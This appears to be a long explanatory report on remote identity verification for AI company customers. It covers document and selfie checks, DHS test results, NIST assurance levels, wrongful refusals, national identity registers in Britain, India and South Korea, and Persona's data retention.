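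None of these tests involves the person holding the card. The signature on Maria's photograph is still valid if her sister scans the chip with her own phone. The signature also doesn't show whether the passport office identified the right applicant, as the case of the gang that sold genuine British passports shows. The chip does give an AI company a clean copy of the photograph that the issuer approved, which is better for comparing faces than a picture taken through scratched plastic. The fingerprints would link the card to a person more reliably, but EU countries allow only authorities to read them.

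### Sweden's passports before and after 1998

Sweden replaced a passport design that was easy to forge. For some years before 1998, the old passport didn't count as everyday proof of identity, so a Swede could fly to New York on a document that the local bank wouldn't accept. The difference made some sense, because border officers had training and equipment that busy bank clerks did not.

Sweden's redesigned passport of 1998 was burgundy, machine-readable and secure enough for banks to accept, but they continued to refuse the old blue ones. Adults' passports were then valid for ten years, so some blue ones must have remained valid for travel until about 2008. Until then, an inspector who knew only that Sweden had introduced a secure passport could still have accepted an insecure one. AI companies face the same problem when they list the documents they accept. "Swedish passport" would have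 been too broad an entry while both designs were in circulation, as "Italian identity card" is now.

Adding signed chips to passports didn't end fraud. By 2013, Swedish passports had carried the chips for eight years, yet they were among the most frequently traded on the black market. The traded passports were genuine, and the usual explanation was that holders could report a passport lost and get a replacement as many times as they liked. Between 2009 and 2013, 6,325 people received four or more passports each. Some had innocent reasons, such as needing a second passport for work, but an innocent reason seems unlikely for the one person who received 18.

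A law of April 2016 limited each person to three passports in five years. This presumably made the trade in passports harder without ending it. People could buy, rent or borrow a passport for a single journey. In 2020 the police reported 450 passports that were either forged or genuine but used by someone who resembled the holder, nearly twice as many as a year earlier.

The redesign and the chip were worthwhile because they made Swedish passports harder to forge, but they couldn't stop holders from selling genuine ones. Sweden addressed that problem with an inexpensive administrative limit on how many passports one person could be issued. An AI company can't set such limits for passport offices, and it normally can't tell how many passports a customer has already been issued.

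### Lists of lost and stolen documents

A Swede who sold a passport and wanted a new one had to report the old one missing. The police could then add its number to a list of lost and stolen documents, and a border guard who checked the list could stop the buyer even if the buyer closely resembled the photograph. Such lists are one of the few defences against impostors that don't depend on comparing faces.

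Most private companies can search only a small part of the records of lost, stolen and blocked documents. In Sweden, for example, a bank employee can phone the Tax Agency with the details on one of its identity cards and ask whether the card is blocked. Swedish banks also have systems for checking whether a document is stolen, but these cover only Swedish documents. The Schengen Information System, a database that European police and border authorities share, covers stolen passports from the whole EU and a few neighbouring countries, but banks can't use it. Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents covers many more countries, but it too is mainly for police and border officers.

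This is understandable. An issuer knows which documents it has cancelled and can answer questions from businesses in its own country. Foreign records usually come from police forces, which share them for police work and under personal data rules that don't provide for giving them to a software company. A list that anyone could search would also help thieves, who could check whether a stolen passport had been reported.

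The restrictions also burden honest people. In 2011, Swedish banks still often turned away customers with valid passports from other EU countries, partly because the banks couldn't find out whether the passports were stolen. The banks recommended that these customers get an identity card from the Tax Agency instead.

An AI company with customers in a hundred countries is in a worse position than those banks. Like them, it could accept only documents that it can look up, but that would exclude most of the world. If it accepts others, a thief can use a passport stolen in Nairobi for an account in California even after the owner has reported the theft, because the report never reaches the company. Checking the chip would not reveal the theft, because the signature on it remains valid. A telephone line like the Tax Agency's is of little use to a business that verifies thousands of people a day,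 even if the agency would answer a foreign company.

The company can still search the lists open to it, directly or through a contractor, and record for each customer whether a search was possible. For a Swedish identity card, "no match" may mean that the issuer has no report of a theft, but for a passport from a country whose list is closed, it means only that nobody checked. A provider that records both results the same way will overestimate how many of its customers' documents have been checked.

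Even a company with complete access to the lists of missing documents would not find those that no one reports. If Maria lends her card to her sister, she has no reason to tell the police that it is missing. The card will pass the printing test and its number will not be on any list, so the company has to notice that the sister's face does not match the photo.

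## Checking a document and a face through a camera

To verify the start-up's account, Maria photographs her identity card and takes a selfie. Software then reads the card's text, compares the card with a template of the genuine design, looks for tampering, compares the face on the card with the selfie, tests whether the selfie shows a live person, and passes or refuses her. US government tests have measured how often commercial products get most of these steps wrong. Many products compare faces well, but most are bad at recognising a fake card.

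### Photographing the card

The software first checks the picture for glare, blur and missing corners, and prompts Maria to try again if it finds any, because every later step works from that picture. *A.10 IAL2 Remote Identity Proofing*, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on an earlier edition of its US identity standard, concedes that an inspector who holds the card can examine it in ways that are hard to match remotely. Some products narrow this gap slightly by filming the card while the customer tilts it. A phone that reads the chip avoids glare and blur because it receives data instead of a picture.

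The company also has to check that the customer is holding a physical card, since a customer could submit an edited file or point the camera at a screen. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require software to capture the document live and test whether it is physically present.

### Reading the text

Next, the software converts the picture into characters. If the card has a machine-readable zone or a barcode, the standard requires a comparison with the printed details. Honest people can fail this comparison. For example, the machine-readable zone of a Swedish passport spells the name Åsa Öberg as AASA OEBERG, so software that expects an exact match will report a discrepancy on a genuine document.

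A competent forger makes the two versions agree, whereas text read from a chip comes with the issuer's signature.

### Looking for a fake

The software then identifies the document's type and version, and compares the layout, typefaces and background pattern with the template for that version. It also looks for signs of alteration, such as a date in a slightly different typeface or a hard edge around the portrait. A clerk holding the document could check more, because a phone picture can blur the finest printing and hide damage to the plastic that the clerk would feel with a thumbnail.

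In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial products on this task, in a series called the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). According to *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026), the testers use genuine and counterfeit documents and smartphone images, and measure the error rates independently. The genuine documents came from Maryland and California, and a laboratory that works with the department's investigators supplied the fraudulent ones.

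Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two of the seven products met the department's limit for accepting fraudulent documents, and only three met its limit for refusing genuine ones. One product met both limits. Another refused 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third refused more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so an applicant would have been at least three times as likely to pass with a fake document as with a genuine one.

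It is unclear how well these figures apply to AI companies. Documents from two American states are easier to check than documents from most of the world, many of which a contractor rarely sees. But the laboratory's forgeries may have been better than those most criminals can buy. It is also unclear whether the products are improving, because the department didn't release detailed results from an earlier round with 12 participants.

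Temoshok and colleagues allow document software to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and refuse up to 10% of genuine ones. That is very loose for the only step that can stop a forger who puts his own photograph on a counterfeit card. The later tests will correctly pass him, because his selfie matches the portrait and a live person is in front of the camera.

### Comparing the selfie with the portrait

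To compare two faces, software converts each into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the lists are and accepts the faces as a match if the score exceeds a threshold. NIST continually tests such algorithms on border, visa and police photographs, but a vendor's good result in those tests covers only one of the seven steps. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) points out that NIST tests the algorithm alone, without the camera, the document check or the liveness test.

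Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested this step with 16 products, 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Ten products met all of DHS's minimum requirements, and five of those also met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But three products failed to match more than half of the pairs of images that came from the same person.

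Some products failed because they couldn't find and crop the portrait on the card, while the selfies caused little trouble. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that products in a previous round had the same problem with portraits, often when images were rotated. A chip in the card would have provided a clean copy of the portrait.

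#### Impostors who resemble the holder

A product's headline error rate usually measures how often a random stranger can pass as the document's holder, but real impostors tend to choose someone who resembles them. When the DHS testers compared people of similar demographics, the median product wrongly matched 11 times as many pairs, and only seven of the 16 products had an acceptable error rate. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000, while its rate for random pairs was below one in 10,000.

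At a rate of one in 5,000, a criminal with 500 stolen passports from people of his own sex and age group has about a 10% chance that the software would match him to at least one (1 − (4,999/5,000)^500 ≈ 0.095). Maria's sister is even harder to screen out because she shares Maria's family features as well as her sex and rough age, so neither of Shufti's rates is much help in estimating how often a sister would pass.

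#### Passport officers as judges of faces

A company could have its staff compare the faces instead. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested how well professionals do this. They sent 34 students to the desks of 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Each student handed over a card with a code. The officer typed the code into a laptop, which displayed a photograph of either that student or another who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the student at the desk.

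The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. The conditions made the task easier, because the photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters had to pick each lookalike from a small and diverse group of students of the same sex. Length of service made no difference to accuracy, even though some officers had been in the job for over 20 years. White and colleagues suggest that the officers had little chance to learn because they rarely found out whether a decision had been right.

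In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photographs with ones that were two years old or came from official documents. They recognised only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person, and the officers did barely better than the students. Individual scores across the tests ranged from below 70% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. An employer would therefore gain more from testing applicants on face matching than from the kind of training these officers had received.

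The experiments aren't directly comparable with the DHS tests, because White and colleagues chose the lookalikes by eye. But the gap between 14% and one in 5,000 is so large that that choice probably explains only part of it. A clerk at a counter can examine the card better than a camera can, but good software is probably better at detecting that the card belongs to someone else.

### Testing for a live person

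A clerk can see that the customer is there in person, but over the internet somebody could hold Maria's picture up to the camera, play a recording of her or wear a mask. An active liveness test checks for this by having the customer do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyses the images. Reading the card's chip doesn't help with this step, because the chip has no information about who is in front of the camera.

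DHS tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection products. Three active products but only one passive product stayed within the department's limit for accepting attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The passive one, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, refused fewer than 0.5% of live people and took 2.3 seconds. An active product from Idemia accepted 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of live people and took 23 seconds. Another active product stopped every attack but refused about 6% of live people, just over the department's 5% limit.

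In an earlier round, a passive product also stopped every attack while staying within a 3% limit for refusing live people on each of the two Android phones, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. So good liveness tests exist, but a company that picks a passive product without checking its test results will probably get a bad one. Temoshok and colleagues require that a product accept fewer than 7% of attacks.

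### Generated documents and faces

A liveness test relies on its pictures coming from a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts a file between the camera and the software that examines the pictures. The file can show a face or a document that an AI model has generated or altered. Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers increasingly combine injection with such forgeries, and that every form of remote check is vulnerable to some degree, including a video call with a trained employee.

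Generated documents make it practical for a forger to try many times. A forger who has to print a convincing card for each attempt won't be tempted by a 10% chance of success. If he only has to generate an image, he can make 20 attempts, and if each has an independent 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 88%. The provider can make this harder by counting attempts from the same phone or with the same face. Temoshok and colleagues recommend recognising devices for this reason, though a forger who also generates the faces only has to disguise the device.

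The standard requires providers to look for signs that a picture didn't come from a real camera, such as software that imitates a camera or a phone. They must also check pictures for traces of manipulation and measure how often their software misses known examples. During video calls, staff must ask for unpredictable actions, such as moving an object between the camera and the face. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that live capture and liveness tests can't stop every such attack.

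There is little evidence on how well products detect AI-generated material. Participants in a 2025 academic competition on detecting faked identity cards found the task difficult, according to Biometric Update. DHS is now extending its tests to AI-generated documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Until those results are available, the 2025 error rates are best read as measures of performance against older kinds of fraud. Image generators have improved since then, and nobody has shown that detectors have kept up.

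Reading the chip stops generated documents, because an image generator can't produce a passport office's digital signature. But the provider still compares the portrait on the chip with a selfie, so a generated selfie is as dangerous as before if the attacker has the real passport.

### From separate tests to a decision

Finally, the software combines the results and passes or refuses the customer. Some providers send doubtful cases to a member of staff.

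| Test | Limit on honest applicants refused (Temoshok and colleagues) | Limit on fraud accepted (Temoshok and colleagues) | DHS tests in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 10% | 10% | 1 of 7 products within both DHS limits |
| Face comparison | 1% | 0.01% | 10 of 16 products met all minimum requirements |
| Liveness | None | Under 7% | 4 of 18 products within the DHS limit for attacks accepted |

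Honest customers have to pass all three tests, so each test adds to the number wrongly refused. If the document test wrongly refuses 10% of them, the liveness test 5% and the face comparison 1%, and the failures are independent, about 85% get through (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85). A product could therefore meet the NIST limits for documents and faces and the DHS limit for liveness, and still refuse about 15% of its honest customers.

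#### The GSA study

That calculation is close to what the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies, found in practice. Between August 2023 and April 2024, it had 3,991 people photograph their identity cards and faces with their own phones. Each person did this with five commercial products, in random order. Fatima and colleagues, who analysed the results, reported that the products wrongly refused 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of participants.

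These figures could be too high or too low for an ordinary customer. Participants never learnt whether they had passed, so they couldn't correct a bad photograph and try again. But the study also left out everyone who gave up before finishing all five checks, and they may have been less comfortable with the technology. Fatima and colleagues didn't report how many refusals came from blurred cards and how many from faces, or how much fraud the products caught. The missing fraud data matters because a product that refuses 10.5% of honest people would be hard to justify if it also passed most forgers.

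One of the five products refused Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones significantly more often than its average. Another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often than its average. Fatima and colleagues called the best product equitable, meaning that every group's refusal rate was within 4.5 percentage points of the product's average. A group with a refusal rate of 14.9% would have met this definition, even though its members would be refused about 40% more often than the average participant. For face comparison and other biometric tests, Temoshok and colleagues allow a group's error rate to be at most 25% worse than the overall rate. Fatima and colleagues' sample was too small to show whether the best product would meet a similar standard for the whole check.

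The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives a much lower figure. The liveness test passed all 148 volunteers, and the face comparison rejected 0.7%, about one person. With so few volunteers, the true rate could easily be 3%. The volunteers submitted selfies, not photographs of documents, so the test seems to have left out the step where commercial products have the most trouble.

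### What the NIST standard requires

NIST grades identity checks at three assurance levels, and its *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sorts the evidence into "fair", "strong" and "superior". A mobile phone account can be fair evidence. Strong evidence carries a portrait or other biometric, and its issuer follows written procedures under public oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also carries data that the issuer has signed cryptographically.

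| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | As level 2 |
| Confirming the details | Comparison with the issuer's records or another credible source | The same, or the issuer's digital signature on superior evidence | As level 2 |
| Linking the evidence to the applicant | A face comparison, a code sent to a confirmed address, a small bank payment or an account login | A similar method for every piece, if the check is remote | A comparison with the strongest piece; the provider also keeps a biometric sample |
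| Setting | Remote or on site | Remote or on site | On site, with a trained agent present or watching by video |

A check of only a photographed document and a selfie reaches none of these levels. One driving licence is enough evidence for level 1, but the provider must also compare the holder's details with an outside source. OpenAI's help page mentions official records in connection with businesses but doesn't describe such a comparison for individuals. For many foreign customers, OpenAI would have no such source to check.

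A photographed passport is no better. If nobody checks the signature on its chip, the passport counts as strong evidence at most, and level 2 requires a second piece. If the provider reads the chip and checks the signature, the passport counts as superior evidence, the signature confirms the details without any outside source, and the selfie links the passport to the applicant. For a customer with a chipped passport and a suitable phone, a provider could go from below level 1 to the evidence required for level 2 by replacing one photograph with a chip reading.

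The standard doesn't ask whether the issuer is a government, so a Swedish bank's identity card could perhaps qualify as strong evidence.

The levels describe a procedure, but following it doesn't guarantee the result. Login.gov, the US government's shared login service, offers level 2 checks. In May 2025 GSA disclosed that accounts with signs of fraud had passed them, as Cruz Cain (2026) told Congress in *Identity Verification*. Login.gov's anti-fraud team expected the attempts to become much more sophisticated. The case shows that level 2 can fail, but not how often, because Cruz Cain gave no number of accounts.

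The standard applies to federal agencies, and AI companies don't have to follow it. Level 3 would be impractical for most of them because they would need a place to meet customers. But a company that restricts its most dangerous tools to a few hundred organisations could meet their representatives in person.

### Who gets refused

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 use false identities. The check stops 95% of these 1,000 and wrongly refuses 3% of the honest applicants.

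| | Applicants | Passed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 969,030 | 29,970 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 969,080 | 30,920 |

About 97% of the people refused are honest. The check is still useful, because only one in about 19,400 accepted customers is an impostor, compared with one in 1,000 applicants.

The assumed 3% rate of wrongful refusals is generous. GSA's best product wrongly refused 10.5%. At that rate, the provider would refuse 104,895 honest people, who would make up more than 99% of all refusals. With ten times as many impostors and the original error rates, honest people would still make up about three-quarters of those refused. The share of attackers is probably higher among applicants for restricted security tools than among people who want a better chatbot, so a refused applicant for those tools may be more likely to be an attacker.

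#### A second attempt

The easiest remedy is to let people try again. If everyone in the example who fails gets one more attempt, and the second result is independent of the first, the number of honest people refused falls from 29,970 to about 900. The number of impostors who pass rises from 50 to about 98. The provider therefore admits roughly 600 more honest customers for each additional impostor.

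The result of a second attempt isn't independent of the first. Somebody who took a bad photograph in poor light will probably pass the next time, but somebody whose document has no template in the software will fail every time. Some people whose faces the software handles badly will also keep failing, and they will come disproportionately from certain groups if the product has the kind of bias that GSA found. Impostors may return with a better forgery.

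#### A human decision

People who keep failing the check need somebody who can overrule the software. Reviewing all 30,920 refusals in the example at five minutes each would take about 2,600 hours, or a year and a half of one employee's time, which is little for a company with a million applicants.

The reviewer would make mistakes too. Reviewers who performed like White and colleagues' passport officers would let in about 28,200 of the honest people and 133 of the 950 impostors. These figures are rough, because the officers judged only faces and many refusals concern the document. The software's verdict can also mislead a reviewer. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports experiments in which people found it harder to overrule a wrong label from an automated system than to judge a pair of faces without one. Reviewers should therefore make their own judgment before they see the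 software's.

Human review is weakest when software searches a whole collection of faces for a possible duplicate, as a provider might do to enforce a limit of one account per person. Temoshok and colleagues require a person to confirm the match before anyone is refused because of such a search. But in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who did this work daily erred on about half of the lists of candidates, no better than untrained students. A provider that finds a possible duplicate should ask the customer for an explanation or more evidence before refusing them.

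#### Refusals that staff can't override

OpenAI lists technical problems during submission among the common reasons for failure. An applicant can therefore fail the check because of a software fault, and OpenAI doesn't let staff override the result. Temoshok and colleagues, by contrast, require that applicants have a way to resolve failures and complaints, and that it be easy to find and use.

Developers have complained online that their verification sessions expired and they couldn't restart them. Some had already paid for access they then couldn't use. One developer in India reported failing with a tax card and three selfies, found no option to try again and asked whether this was a bug. Tax cards aren't among the documents that OpenAI lists, so the refusal may have followed the rules, but the developer had no way to tell. These complaints show the problems a refusal can cause an honest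 person, but not how often they happen, because people rarely post about identity checks that go smoothly.

A hobbyist who is refused may need only the access they already have. If a small firm's product needs a newer model, another employee can verify the account. A freelancer who works alone has no colleague to do this, and retaking the selfie won't help if the software can't read their document.

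## Linked databases and the records that identity checks leave

Maria's check takes a few minutes, but a contractor may keep the pictures of her card and face for a year or longer. National identity schemes leave similar records, and people have often objected to the records more than to the cards. The arguments in Britain, India and South Korea have been about three different things that people tend to group together as "the database", and AI companies now keep a version of each.

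### Register, linking number and log

A central register is a single database with an entry for every person. A linking number is a personal number that many separate databases share, so anyone with access to two of them can join their records on the same person. A log lists each check of a person's identity, usually with the time and the organisation that requested it. A country can have one of these without the others. For example, the American Social Security number links tax, credit and employment records, although no agency keeps a register of every American's fingerprints.

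A leak from a register exposes everyone in it at once. Officials can also search a register for a type of person instead of a named individual. Dutch population registers recorded people's religion before the Second World War, which helped the German occupiers find Jews. But a register is the best of the three at catching duplicates. An issuer that compares each new applicant's face or fingerprints with those of everyone already enrolled can notice that the same woman applied last year under another name, though it still has to find out which name is hers.

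A linking number reveals little by itself, but it makes other leaks worse. If a clinic and an online shop both store it, a thief with both files can match a patient to her home address even if many people share her name. Officials can link tax and health records in the same way. The number also helps expose false identities through contradictions between records, such as a pension that someone still collects years after the pensioner's death. It does not expose a person who has two numbers, because each seems to belong to a different person.

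A log that contains only times and names of organisations can still reveal a lot, since one of the organisations may be a fertility clinic or a divorce lawyer. Of the three, only a log can show that one card was used in Malmö and Madrid within the same hour. Logs can also protect people against officials, as in Estonia, where people can check many of their records to see which public bodies have viewed them, and can complain if a body had no reason to.

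### Britain's National Identity Register

Britain's Identity Cards Act 2006 provided for a register that would hold each resident's name, past and present addresses, photograph and fingerprints. Each resident would get a new registration number, which would be stored with the numbers of their other documents, such as their passport. The Act also provided for a record of each time someone received information from a person's entry.

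Ministers wanted to use the register against illegal working, benefit fraud and terrorism, and to make public services more efficient. Tony Blair, then prime minister, added in 2007 that the police could compare its fingerprints with those from 900,000 unsolved crimes. People who had supported a card for proving their right to work could reasonably see this as a different proposal.

A London School of Economics study in 2005 put the cost of the identity card scheme at £10.6 billion to £19.2 billion over ten years, while the government expected to spend £584 million a year. Civil liberties groups objected more to the log of checks, because the state would gradually acquire a record of everyone's dealings if banks, employers and hospitals all checked people against the register. In November 2007, the government admitted that the tax authority had lost two discs in the post, with the child benefit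 records of 25 million people on them. The discs had nothing to do with identity cards, but the loss made it much harder to argue that the government would keep a more sensitive database safe.

The coalition government that took office in May 2010 repealed the Act before the end of the year. By then only about 15,000 people had bought a card for £30, and they got no refund. Contractors destroyed the register's hard disks in February 2011. The scheme ended too early to show whether the register would have caught many false identities.

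Repeal removed the new number and the log, but Britain still had a large register of faces because the Passport Office keeps applicants' photographs. In August 2025 the campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International reported that police facial recognition searches of passport photographs had risen from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Few people who applied for a passport ten years earlier can have expected the police to search their photographs this way.

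In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced that, by the end of the Parliament, workers would have to use a digital ID to prove their right to work. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the plan, and in January 2026 the government dropped the requirement. Ministers had described a federated design, in which departments keep their own records instead of pooling them. This design addresses concerns about a single register better than concerns about a log of identity checks. If each check on a new employee passes through a government server, the server can record who hired whom and when, regardless of which department keeps the underlying data.

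### India's Aadhaar

India has the largest identity register in the world. Since 2010 the Unique Identification Authority of India has issued more than 1.4 billion 12-digit Aadhaar numbers. It holds ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph for nearly every adult. In the year to March 2025, ration shops, banks and government offices asked the authority about 27 billion times to confirm that a person matched a number.

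#### The case on duplicates

Aadhaar's defenders argue that before it existed, nobody could tell how many people were claiming benefits twice, because a family could hold ration cards under several names. The authority that runs Aadhaar compares each new applicant's fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already on the register. When it measured the system's accuracy in 2012, with 84 million people on the register, the system missed 0.035% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.057% of honest applicants. At that rate, a million honest applicants would produce about 570 false alarms, few enough for staff to examine by hand. The Indian government said in November 2024 that Aadhaar and digitised records had helped it remove 58 million fake ration cards.

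The error rates came from the authority itself, and India's national auditor reported in 2022 that the authority had cancelled more than 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019. That is still fewer than one in 2,500 of the numbers issued by then, a good result for any identity system. The ration card figure is weaker evidence, because a cancelled card may have belonged to someone who had died, moved away or failed to complete the paperwork. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera have argued that ration shops mostly cheat real recipients by giving them less than they are due, which fingerprint checks do not prevent.

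Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested part of this in a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand, covering 15 million recipients of subsidised food. Requiring a fingerprint at the shop did not by itself reduce theft, but it cut benefits by about 10% for people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. Theft fell substantially only later, when the state began using the fingerprint transaction records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have in stock. That reform also reduced what honest recipients got.

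#### Failed matches

In 2018 the authority's chief executive told the Supreme Court that authentication for government services succeeded 88% of the time. Many of the failures were presumably first attempts by people who then tried another finger. But manual labourers and old people often have worn fingerprints, and some fail every time. At 27 billion checks a year, even a 1% failure rate would mean 270 million failures. Being wrongly refused at a ration shop may leave someone without food, which is more serious than being wrongly refused an AI company's software.

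#### The 2018 ruling

India's Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and income tax in September 2018, by four votes to one. It struck down the provision that had let private companies demand authentication, and the rules that made people link their numbers to bank accounts and mobile phones. It also cut the time the authority could keep authentication records from five years to six months. The court left the register in place but limited the linking of databases and the keeping of logs, which suggests that the judges took the distinction between the register and these uses of it seriously.

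Parliament loosened the limit on private companies in 2019, when it let banks and telephone companies use Aadhaar if the customer agreed. Rules issued in January 2025 let other private companies apply for government approval to use it.

#### Leaks around the register

In 2017 researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society, in Bangalore, found that four government websites might have exposed about 130 million Aadhaar numbers, many of them alongside bank account details. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune* paid 500 rupees, then about £6, for a login that showed the name, address and photograph linked to any Aadhaar number she typed in. The authority replied that the biometric data was safe and named the reporter in a complaint to the police.

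The authority may well have been right about the fingerprints. But the numbers leaked from the websites of offices that used them, and the addresses leaked through logins issued too freely. Guarding a central database well doesn't help much when thousands of offices need copies of some of its contents.

### South Korea's resident numbers

A South Korean resident number has 13 digits. The first six give the date of birth, and the seventh gives the sex and century of birth. The government introduced the numbers in 1968, after North Korean commandos had tried to kill the president. Banks, shops and websites later adopted them. Many websites accepted a resident number and the matching name as proof of identity, so anyone who knew both could open an account in that person's name.

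From 2007, a South Korean law required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments, in order to reduce abuse and defamation. This led websites to store the resident registration numbers of much of the population. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of up to 35 million users of the Nate portal and the Cyworld social network, in a country of about 50 million people. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in August 2012, partly because it had not clearly reduced illegal posts.

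This is probably the closest precedent for identity checks on AI customers. The law was a response to real misuse, but it also left private companies holding personal data that most of them hadn't needed and couldn't protect.

The leaks continued. In January 2014 prosecutors revealed that a credit bureau employee had copied the records of about 20 million customers of three card companies onto a portable drive and sold them. The card companies had given him access to work on anti-fraud software. In October that year the Associated Press reported an estimate that thieves had obtained the numbers of 80% of the population.

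A bank can replace a stolen card in a week because only the bank needs to know the new number. Replacing a Korean resident number is harder because employers, hospitals, insurers and schools would each have to update their records. Until 2017, a leak was not grounds for getting a new number. Koreans can now apply to a committee, but they have to show that the leak has harmed them or might. The new number keeps the digits for date of birth and sex.

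South Korea's government has banned companies from collecting resident numbers without a legal basis. Websites usually verify customers through the customers' phone companies instead, and can receive a code, called connecting information, derived from the resident number. The code is safer than the number because a thief can't open an account with it alone. But each person's code is the same on every website, so two companies can still use it to join their records.

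Sweden never had this problem to the same degree, although Swedes give their personal number to employers, doctors and gyms. The Tax Agency gives most people's numbers to anyone who asks, so a sensible business checks identity with BankID or an ID card instead of the number. The number can still be used to link a person's records.

A photographed passport resembles the Korean number more than the Swedish one because the provider treats the picture as evidence of identity. A thief who steals the picture can therefore try to use it with another provider. Live capture makes this harder but not impossible.

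### What an AI company's check leaves behind

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, whose *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026) lists far more data than pictures of a document and a face. With the person's express consent, Persona also makes a face template, a list of numbers used to compare faces. It may record the device's internet address, operating system and browser settings, and infer the city. It may also ask the person's mobile network about the phone and its account, and consult credit bureaus, national identity registries and social media. Which of these it does depends on the verification method.

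Anthropic's own list is shorter. It covers the image of the document and the information on it, a photograph or video of the person, face templates, and the result of the check. The text took effect on 8 July 2026 and is available on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies. Users complained when Anthropic added this clause, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, though Anthropic had already announced identity checks. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that the July changes apply only to consumer accounts. If Maria's start-up buys API access, its contract with Anthropic governs its data instead.

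The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is even vaguer. It mentions information that people give OpenAI or a vendor "to establish your identity or age", but does not list the pictures or the template.

#### How long the records last

Persona destroys face scans either when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona. The client company chooses the period. For age checks, Persona deletes everything by default as soon as it has a result, so quick deletion is technically possible.

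OpenAI's retention period is one year, according to Rick Song, Persona's chief executive. Song gave the figure in an email exchange with a security researcher, which *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) reproduces in full. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* reports that Anthropic's policy gives no retention period for documents, selfies or face templates. Anthropic says on its help page that Persona must delete the data within limits that Anthropic sets, but the page doesn't give those limits, so customers can't check them there before photographing their passports.

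| Record | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Images of the document and face | Persona | OpenAI: one year, according to Song. Anthropic: not published. Persona's maximum: three years |
| Face template | Persona | Up to three years, as the client instructs |
| Device data from the check | Persona | As the client instructs |
| Result of the check | Persona and the AI company | Not published |
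| Consumer chats | The AI company | OpenAI: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions. Anthropic: five years if the user allows training on them |

Retention periods can change after the customer has agreed to them, because a court or other legal authority can order a company to keep data it promised to delete. From May to September 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case.

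#### Who can get them

Anthropic can view the images through Persona's platform, for example to decide an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. Persona uses Amazon, Google and the database company MongoDB to process face data, mainly in data centres in the United States and Germany. A customer's identity check therefore involves several companies besides Anthropic, though contracts limit what they may do.

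Persona may also give face scans to governments if a law, a warrant or a subpoena requires it. OpenAI's policy is much broader. It lets the company share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or other third parties if it decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has broken its terms. OpenAI could presumably use this power to warn another AI company about a customer it had banned. Such a warning might be valuable if the ban was right, but other companies could then also turn away a customer who had been wrongly banned.

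Anthropic's help page and its July privacy policy set different limits on disclosing customers' data. The help page says that identity data stays with the customer, Anthropic and its fraud prevention partners, except where valid legal process requires disclosure. The privacy policy also allows Anthropic to disclose personal data where it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, address illegal activity or enforce its terms. The help page is more specific, so Anthropic may intend it to take priority for identity documents, but it would be better if it said so. The January version of the policy already let Anthropic disclose data to assist official investigations and protect people's safety, so the July clause is less of a change than it might seem.

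Either company could also pass personal data to a buyer in a merger or bankruptcy. Under Persona's terms, US residents agree to bring any dispute individually, so they might be unable to sue Persona as a group over a leak.

### Persona's exposed code

On 16 February 2026, vmfunc and two other researchers published a report on Persona, based on code that the company had left readable on the internet. Some later accounts confused this exposure with a theft of identity documents.

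A website's front end is the part that runs in the visitor's browser. Companies usually compress its code before publishing it, which makes it hard to read. A source map reverses the compression so that engineers can find faults. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's own account, Harris (2026) explains that an engineer had left source maps open on a test site created on 4 February. Persona heard about the report at 5:10 pm on the day it was published and took the site down 24 minutes later.

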